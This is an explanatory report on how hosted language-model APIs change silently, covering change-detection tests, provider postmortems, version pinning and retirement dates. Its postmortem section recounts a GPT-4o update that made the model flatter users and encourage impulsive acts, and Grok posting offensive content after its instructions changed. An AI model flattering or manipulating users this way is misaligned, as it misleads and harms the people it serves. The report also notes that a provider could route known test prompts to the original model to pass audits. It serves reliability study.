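| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | at most 0.43 | at least 65% |
| Four others | 17 | 4.6 | 3 | 0.7 | 52% |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 42% |

The study found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. By the rule of three, 6.9 years without a change give a 95% upper bound of 3/6.9, or about 0.43 changes a year. At the pooled rate of 0.86, the study should have found about six changes at OpenAI, with about a 0.3% chance of finding none. OpenAI's endpoints in the study were evidently more stable than average, so the average is a poor forecast for a firm that uses one of them. It is just as misleading for a customer of Fireworks, whose endpoints changed more than twice as often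 as the average.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The companies that host these models choose their own serving software, chips and number formats, and can change any of these even though the published weights stay fixed. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of observation, or 0.27 a year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or 1.1 a year.

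The stability of the same open-weight model can differ greatly between hosts. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked Moonshot's Kimi K2 with a test that compares samples of short answers every few hours. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable. At another host, DeepInfra, the test detected a change in nearly every new sample. A yearly rate of change means little for an endpoint like DeepInfra's, which seems to vary constantly instead of moving from one steady state to another.

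The assumption that changes are independent is also doubtful. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, and a host that updates its serving software may alter many endpoints at once. Most of the changes are also unconfirmed. The strict alarm probably missed small changes, and because it compares neighboring days, it could also miss a large change that happened gradually.

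A more basic problem is that these changes need not affect accuracy, so detecting one does not show that a reliability estimate is out of date. On one Chutes endpoint, for example, the top tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, which would not necessarily make any answer worse.

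If only one change in five matters to users, the pooled rate falls to 0.17 a year, and 84% of estimates would still be valid after the first year, counting only silent changes to the model. If every change matters, the figure is 42%. The field study can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the researchers did not measure accuracy before and after each change.

### Detecting changes from output alone

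Most providers do not return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), from the same group, presents B3IT, a test that doesn't need them. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied.

Let δ be the difference between the model's scores for tokens A and B, and T the temperature. If no other token has a real chance, the probability of A is

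Pr[A] = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

With an exact tie, δ is zero and each token appears half the time. Now suppose a small change to the model raises δ to 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so a tester who used to see two different answers now sees only one. For an ordinary prompt, where A already leads by a wide margin, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature.

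To find tied prompts, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This often works, partly because computers store the scores with limited precision and partly because server load causes fluctuations. Chauvin and colleagues found tied prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later sends each prompt three more times.

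Three answers to one prompt are too few, because if the model is equally likely to return either of two tokens, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time by chance. With five independent prompts, the chance that the three answers agree on every prompt is only about 0.1%.

In tests on altered models, B3IT scored 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, close to log-probability tracking. An improved form of model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

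The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change was independently confirmed, because the provider, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that from January 29 it would send requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. A firm that kept using the old name would have received answers from a model it had never tested, and would not have known unless it read the changelog.

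Eight changes in 3.3 years of combined observation come to about 2.4 a year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers chose endpoints partly for their low price and used a different test with a different alarm. The observation period was also so short that a single event could change the rate substantially, and with only eight events, the plausible range is from about 1 to nearly 5 changes a year. Two of the eight changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two hosts within the same weeks and may have had a common cause.

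### Blind spots

The tests cover only part of the market. When Chauvin and colleagues queried the endpoints available through OpenRouter, only 23% of those that answered returned log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that Anthropic did not offer them. The 189 endpoints in the field study included none of Anthropic's or Google's own, so the study's rates don't apply to Claude or Gemini.

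B3IT reaches more endpoints but has trouble with models that reason before they answer, because it needs the first word the model produces and some providers hide the reasoning. It failed on two OpenAI open-weight models hosted by Amazon for this reason. It also works best at temperature 0, and some newer models reject any temperature other than the default. Kim (2026) reports this in *When the Model Retires*, using records from software developers who had to replace a model that its provider had withdrawn.

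A provider can also interfere with the tests, deliberately or not. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive. A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompts and send only those to the original model. Cai and colleagues say this would pass any audit that relies on known questions. Chauvin and colleagues think few providers would risk their reputation by doing this.

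A test that checks only the first token of an answer would miss some changes. For example, a provider could save money at busy times by making the model end its answers sooner. The tests also query the endpoint that programmers use, so they can miss changes to the chat app, which has its own system prompt and search tools. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times, and a test of xAI's endpoints for programmers would probably not have detected any of them. The tax firm could cover more of its own system by sending the test prompts through the finished assistant, if the assistant passes them on unchanged.

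For these reasons, a test that detects no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers of well-known models and warned against treating the results as certification of those that passed, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

An alarm does not identify the cause. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick a number, letter or color from a list, and compare how often it chooses each option. With 250 requests, which cost less than five cents for the four models they priced, the method nearly always detected when they replaced one model with another. But for some models, a minor change in the settings set off the same alarm even though the model had not been replaced. Miao and colleagues cannot tell from the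 output alone whether a model was substituted or was given a hidden instruction or a search tool.

Usually only the provider can confirm whether a hosted model has changed. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes on their endpoints. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

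## Provider investigations of reported declines in quality

Providers can look up what they changed and when, and a few have investigated user complaints and published what they found. Each account describes one episode in detail, including which layer of the system changed, how long the change was in place, and often why tests before release missed the problem.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

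Claude Code combines a Claude model with a harness, the software that supplies the system prompt, runs the model's commands and controls how much of the earlier session the model sees at each step. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

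On April 23, Anthropic attributed reported declines in Claude Code's quality to three changes to its harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes also affected Claude Cowork (a related product) and the Agent SDK (a kit for building agents), but not the API.

The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium on March 4. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic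 restored high effort as the default on April 7, after 34 days.

The second change was meant to save users money. Anthropic stores the processed text of a session for a while, which makes the next request cheaper, and deletes it when the session stays idle. On March 26, Anthropic began to clear old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, since the model would have to process the whole text again anyway. The harness should have done this once per idle period, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

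The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10, after 15 days.

Long-idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were not rare for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he wrote more prompts in them than in new ones. Tests that always start a fresh session omit these prompts, even though they make up more than half of the input from a user like Willison.

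The third change was a line in the system prompt instructing Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added the line because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. After the line passed several weeks of internal tests, Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. It also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

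During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20, after four days. The figure comes from one of several tests, so it doesn't measure the average loss for users. A drop of that size is also hard to detect. If a model solves 80% of tasks, comparing two prompts on separate samples takes almost 1,400 tasks per sample to reduce the margin of error on the difference to three points. Running both prompts on the same tasks would usually require fewer.

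Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users on different dates, and many employees were using non-public builds of Claude Code. Specific examples from users eventually helped identify the faults. Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first change. Customers learned of the reasoning bug 28 days after it appeared and 13 days after the fix, too late to retest while it was active.

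InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings fit the three changes, but an analysis of past sessions can't fully separate a change in the tool from a change in the tasks it was given.

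InfoQ also mentions a Reddit user who found instructions to be "short and concise" in the system prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the length limit. This wording differs from the 25-word and 100-word limits, so both Anthropic's account and the user's may be right. Another commenter objected that Anthropic had published benchmark scores obtained with an older system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users.

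### Three serving faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces an earlier wave of complaints to faults in the software and servers that run the model.

On August 5, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began, and finished rolling out the fix to all platforms by September 18.

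Misrouting 0.8% of requests could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request had failed. Two tests of 1,000 questions each can't reliably detect a drop that small. Complaints would also have been a weak signal. If one in 1,000 normal answers and one in 100 degraded answers drew a complaint, complaints would rise by about 7% with 0.8% of answers degraded and more than double with 16% degraded.

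The fault also affected users unevenly, which an average would not show. Once the system had sent a user's message to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's next messages there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, less than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted, and on Amazon's the share peaked at 0.18%. Two firms that requested the same snapshot could therefore get very different reliability depending on where they bought it.

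On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters and code could contain obvious mistakes. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token, which Anthropic installed on August 25 or 26. The old code sometimes dropped the most likely token from the candidates, because different steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently and could rank different tokens first. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, they exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong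 results, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

According to the Japanese translation of its report, *最近発生した 3 件の問題のポストモーテム* (2025), Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, and it normally spot-checks a change and releases it to a small "canary" group first, but none of this caught the faults in time. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a test that grades only the final result can miss many small errors. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic started investigating only late that month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

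InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test could have compared the shortcut's result with an exact calculation, regardless of how visible the mistakes were in Claude's responses. But it would have caught the bug only if it covered the batch sizes at which the shortcut failed.

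Anthropic's understanding of the problem also changed during its investigation. On September 9, it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later, it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. A customer who resumed normal use of Opus 3 because of the first notice would have done so too early. The page lists the API among the affected services, so the issues also affected firms that use their own harness.

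### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

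The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, and people who like flattery will reward it both in training and in the A/B test. No test before release measured sycophancy directly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it.

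By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours and was complete five days after the release began. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information.

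### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In the early hours of May 14, 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without authorization so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa even when people asked about baseball. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

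After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. On July 7, however, an update to other code added outdated instructions to what Grok received, which shows that a published prompt can be an incomplete record of a model's instructions. xAI noticed undesirable answers the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

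The cause of Grok's antisemitic posts that week is less certain than xAI suggested in its statement. Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that xAI had also edited the published prompt the weekend before, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Because the two changes came so close together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### Reports from the second half of 2026

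On September 12, 2026, the product lead for OpenAI's coding tool Codex announced that the team had found and fixed several defects after complaints about the quality of GPT-6 Astra. The team had confirmed the problems with some of the users, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). This case is confirmed, though much less detailed than Anthropic's.

Other reports from these months are harder to classify. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer says that around September 1 GPT-5.6 Sol suddenly stopped taking visibly longer over complex requests and began behaving like a faster, simpler model. OpenAI's support staff confirmed an outage and said it was over, but the customer's problems continued. The cause could have been a change in routing, less time for reasoning, or the customer paying closer attention after the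 outage.

Status notices can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) opened on October 27 with a warning of "degraded performance" in three parts of the API and gave no cause. Companies often use that phrase for slow or failed responses, so the notice is not evidence that the model's answers got worse.

### Would pinning or repeated tests have helped?

The table covers the nine changes whose providers gave enough detail to judge. The last two columns are inferences from their accounts.

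| Change | Layer | Time to reversal | Would a pinned snapshot have prevented it? | Would the original tests have caught it if repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Model | 5 days | Yes, for API users | No |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Hours | No | Unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that adds instructions | 16 hours | No | Unknown |
| Claude, wrong servers | Routing | 30 days | No | Unlikely |
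| Claude, stray characters | Serving software | 3 to 8 days | No | Unlikely |
| Claude, lost tokens | Serving software | About 10 to 18 days | No | Unlikely |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Computation per answer | 34 days | No | Yes, as a slight drop |
| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | Conversation history | 15 days | No | No |
| Claude Code, length limit | System prompt | 4 days | No | No |

Pinning a snapshot would have prevented only the change to GPT-4o, and only for programs that use the API, because the ChatGPT app does not offer pinning. A firm that also wrote its own harness would have avoided the changes to Claude Code and to Grok on X, and only Anthropic's three serving faults would still have affected it. But it would have had to test its own prompts and handling of conversation history.

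When people use someone else's harness, the model they choose may not handle every subtask. According to InfoQ, Reddit users pointed out that Claude Code sends some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model and that this is visible only in detailed logs.

Repeating the original tests would have helped even less. The GPT-4o update and the length limit had passed them, and the reasoning bug appeared only in a situation the tests did not cover. The tests did show that lower reasoning effort reduced quality, but Anthropic thought the shorter waits were worth it. A test run through the public service might have detected the misrouting at its peak, and Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests there continuously.

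However, these cases make testing look worse than it is. When a test catches a harmful change before release, users never see the change and the provider has no complaints to explain. The published cases are therefore almost all changes that tests missed or that a provider released despite a warning.

Providers seem to reverse faults sooner when they are more conspicuous. Grok's posts were public and offensive, and xAI acted within a day. OpenAI took three days to recognize the flattery. Most of the faults that made ordinary work somewhat worse lasted about ten days or longer. The exceptions were the stray characters, which are easy to spot in an English answer, and the length limit, which Anthropic found while it was already investigating. There are too few cases to be sure, but if the pattern holds, modest drops in accuracy, which most easily spoil a reliability estimate, are also among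 the slowest faults to be noticed.

### Complaints without a confirmed cause

Nobody can calculate a rate of harmful changes from these reports, because providers decide which episodes to investigate and publish. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share this much technical detail. OpenAI mentioned five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year but published a comparable account of only the one it withdrew. Outside statistical monitoring has detected many more suspected changes than providers have explained.

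The reports also don't include the number of complaints that had no cause in the system. Some users complain at all times, which is why Anthropic twice mistook the first signs of real faults for normal variation. A confirmed fault also doesn't explain every complaint made in the same weeks. For example, none of the three changes to Claude Code was active between April 10 and April 16, so a decline first noticed on April 13 needs another explanation.

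Users may report a decline because they notice more faults as they gain experience. A newcomer may be impressed that a model writes working code at all, and only later learn where it tends to go wrong. Suppose that 4% of answers contain an error, and that a user recognizes a quarter of these errors at first and half three months later. The user then notices errors in 2% of answers instead of 1%, although the reliability estimate is as accurate as before. Reading other people's complaints could have the same effect, because users learn what to look for.

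Users' growing experience alone can't easily explain a sudden jump in complaints among many users, such as the one on August 29, 2025, the day Anthropic changed its load balancing. It better explains a slow increase. A provider could distinguish a fault from growing experience by grouping users by sign-up date. A fault would raise complaints among new and long-standing users on the same day, while growing experience would raise them at about the same time after sign-up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included that comparison in its account.

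## Document audits of what version pinning keeps fixed

A pinned identifier keeps only part of a deployed system fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing Claude identifier and releases each new version under a new identifier. The software around the weights can still change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each token. Anthropic tells customers that an update to this software is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

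Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had become worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment that Willison quotes, that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran exactly the same software, and that he saw nowhere drift could happen. In 2025, Anthropic still told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. That August, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made answers worse even though the weights stayed the same, as promised.

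OpenAI says that a snapshot keeps performance and behavior consistent, which is a broader promise than fixed weights. But on September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how they encoded images without changing the models' names. It disclosed the fix, including the date and the models affected, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI has also added a monitor to GPT-6 Astra that checks for signs of misalignment during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made the monitor stricter, more tasks could end unfinished even with the same snapshot.

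For the tax assistant, a pinned identifier would work out roughly as follows.

| Part of the assistant | Does pinning keep it fixed? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes at OpenAI and Anthropic, "usually" at Google | The provider |
| Serving software | No | The provider |
| Provider's safety filters and monitors | No | The provider |
| Results from web search | No | The provider and anyone who publishes online |
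| System prompt and the firm's own code | No | The firm |

Customers of a chat app have even less control. In January 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality by changing its system prompt.

Some identifiers cover more than a model. Google gives its Antigravity agent a dated name that also fixes the agent's built-in tools. The September 2026 version edits files by replacing a range of lines, while the May version rewrote the whole file. A firm that pins the agent therefore keeps both the model and its tools until that version shuts down. Google scheduled the May version to shut down 18 days after it released the September one.

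### Aliases and redirected names

The form of a model name doesn't show whether it refers to a fixed version. The Claude name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. The only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which also has no date.

Some aliases change often. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, about once every seven weeks. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A firm that tested "chat-latest" in late June and used it in production anyway would have been running a different model by mid-August.

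The alias "deepseek-chat" kept changing for much longer. Abraham and Bucknall traced it through ten documented releases over 19 months from May 2024, or about one every two months. DeepSeek's release notes recorded these changes, but customers who looked only at their own code would have seen the same model name throughout.

In April 2026, DeepSeek announced that the name would stop working on July 24 and would point to "deepseek-v4-flash" until then. Customers who switched to the more specific name did not get a fixed model either, because at the end of July DeepSeek upgraded the V4-Flash API to a version with the same architecture and size but new fine-tuning. DeepSeek also upgraded V4-Flash's successor, V4.1 Flash, on October 17.

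Google has redirected model names that it calls stable. In July 2026, Google recommended stable models for most production apps and gave "gemini-3.5-flash" as its example. On October 8, Google started sending requests for that model to "gemini-3.6-flash", and requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to "gemini-3.8-flash". Gemini 3.7 Flash had been available for 56 days. Google announced both redirects in its public log on the day they took effect.

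Google later announced more redirects. On September 18 it wrote that it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. But on November 2 it announced that from December 1 it would redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will go to another model from December 15.

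Google publishes the date and the new model for each of these redirects, so none is a silent update. A redirect can still do more harm to a reliability estimate than a shutdown would. When a provider shuts a model down, requests fail and the firm notices. After a redirect, the firm's customers get plausible answers from a model the firm may never have tested. Google handles retirement differently on Google Cloud, where applications get errors when a model reaches its retirement date.

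### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall audited nine developers that offer their models through public APIs and seven companies that host models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions about each developer, such as whether customers can pin a version and how much notice they get before it becomes unavailable. It has four separate questions about each host.

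One person scored all the providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. The rater recorded the source, date and exact passage for each score, and used archived web pages where documents had changed. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently. Where every provider scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

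| What the audit looked for | Developers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A published map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
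| The snapshot currently used in the chat app | 0 of 7 |

A second rater might have changed some of the middle figures, because deciding whether a provider has properly documented a snapshot takes judgment. The zeros are more reliable, but they mean only that the public can't find the information. A provider may still keep exact internal records of what it tested and what it serves.

OpenAI published 40 pages of GPT-5 safety results for systems it called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers could request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't connect the names, so a customer who pinned that snapshot could not tell which results, if any, applied to it.

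Anthropic came closest to closing this gap by stating that it had evaluated the final, released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score makes sense for a cautious estimate of danger, but it does not measure how the released snapshot behaves.

A provider's total score is a poor guide to how stable its models are. OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere got the highest percentage of the points available to it, although its terms of use prohibit benchmarking. The audit counts six of the nine developers as restricting outside tests, but only Cohere explicitly bans them. The other five forbid customers from building competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Such a clause is unlikely to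 stop the tax firm from testing its own assistant, but it could deter a rival with the skill to check a provider's claims.

The scores for hosts differ even less. Six of the seven met three of the four criteria, and only Together AI disclosed the number format it runs each model in. Customers can still get quite different systems from different hosts. Microsoft's Azure runs GPT-5 models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 10, 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it. A firm could have kept its snapshot longer by moving to Amazon, but would have had to test the assistant again there.

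*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reviewed the documents of seven developers and six hosts and also found no provider whose public documents fully connect a safety evaluation to the system in use. The paper could be an earlier version of the Scorecard project, because the samples are similar and both mention "silent updates" and a "chain of custody". But Abraham and Bucknall do not cite it or mention a connection. Since the two audits may not be independent, their agreement adds little to the evidence from either one.

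*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* includes four small experiments. In these, behavior varied between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages on the same system, and over 30 days of repeated prompts. The cause could not be determined in any of these cases because no public record tied the system to a tested version. As a partial remedy for research, the paper proposes that studies relying on a hosted model include a small set of checks that readers could run again later, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests.

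### Content hashes and private copies

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, offers a stronger form of pinning. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of files. Changing even one bit of a file changes the code completely, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. Replicate also keeps old versions available under their hashes.

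Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served files are identical to the tested ones. That is true only if Replicate reports the hash honestly, because an outsider can't see which files the server has loaded. The hash also covers only the files that went into it, so search results, the provider's filters, and the server's settings and load can still change.

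Hashes would still make promises easier to check. A developer could publish the hash of the tested weights in its safety report and return the hash of the served weights with each answer. Customers could then detect a mismatch, and a developer that reported a false hash would be making a specific false claim instead of a vague one. Abraham and Bucknall use Replicate's example to argue that no fundamental technical limitation prevents such links elsewhere.

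A firm can avoid relying on a provider's claims by downloading a model with public weights and running it on its own machines. It can then compute the file's hash itself, keep the file indefinitely and decide when to change the serving software. It can also run the calculations in a way that doesn't depend on the load, although this makes answers slower.

These advantages disappear if the firm rents the same model from a host. In the monitoring study by Chauvin and colleagues, most suspected changes affected open-weight models on other companies' servers. A firm that runs its own copy must fix security holes in the serving software itself, and each fix could change the model's answers.

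Developers also do not always publish the weights of their newest models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) reported that DeepSeek launched an updated V4 Pro in August 2026, initially only through its API, although it had already released the weights of its April and July models.

### What pinning gains

Even if pinning fixes only the weights, it removes a large source of temporal drift, because new weights can change the answer to any request, while a new tax law affects only some requests. OpenAI gave this reason for offering pinned versions in 2023, according to a passage in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on its developer forum. The company warned that the new model might do worse on some tasks, although most of its measurements had improved.

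Pinning also makes it easier to explain a change. Suppose the tax firm repeats its test in March with the same questions and a corrected answer key, and accuracy has fallen by six points, much more than chance would explain. If the firm used an alias, a change in the weights is an obvious possible cause. If it pinned the snapshot and the provider kept its promise, the firm can focus its search for the cause on the new law, its own code, the search tool and the serving software.

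Above all, pinning lets the firm choose when to switch models. It can keep one model through the filing season and switch in May, when few customers would notice a problem. Before switching, it can test the old and new snapshots on the same questions, as OpenAI recommends. A firm that uses an alias may not find a reason to compare them until the old model is no longer available.

Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old snapshot gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. The new one corrects 30 of its errors and makes 10 new ones, so it gets 970 right. With b new errors and c corrections among n questions, the difference and its approximate 95% margin of error are

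difference = (c − b)/n

margin ≈ 1.96 · √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The improvement is two points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 questions each, with accuracies of 95% and 97%, would give a margin of about 1.7 points. The firm can also read the 10 new errors and decide whether any is serious enough to cancel the move.

Repeated tests of a pinned model give the same results only on average, and providers are removing some settings that let testers reduce the variation in answers. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting for all its models in the API version of October 21, 2026. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't return log-probabilities, so testers can't use Chauvin and colleagues' cheapest test to check whether its snapshot has stayed the same.

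### Retirement dates

Pinning lasts only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot available. The lifetimes below run from the date in a snapshot's name to its retirement. They cover 13 OpenAI text models that have a shutdown date and 11 Claude models that Anthropic has already retired.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Lifetime of dated snapshots | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | 12 to 30 months, median 18 | Fail |
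| Anthropic | 60 days | 12 to 25 months, median 14 | Fail |
| Google, Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews | Under 5 months for three stable models redirected in late 2026 | Fail or go to another model |

The Google figure covers only models for which Google's recent notices give both dates, so it is not typical of all Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, for example, lasted much longer.

The notice providers actually give before retiring a model varies. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. This gave customers three months, half OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement. Anthropic gave customers of Claude Opus 3 more than six months' notice in 2025. Its six retirement announcements from December 2025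 to November 2026 each gave between 60 and 62 days, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

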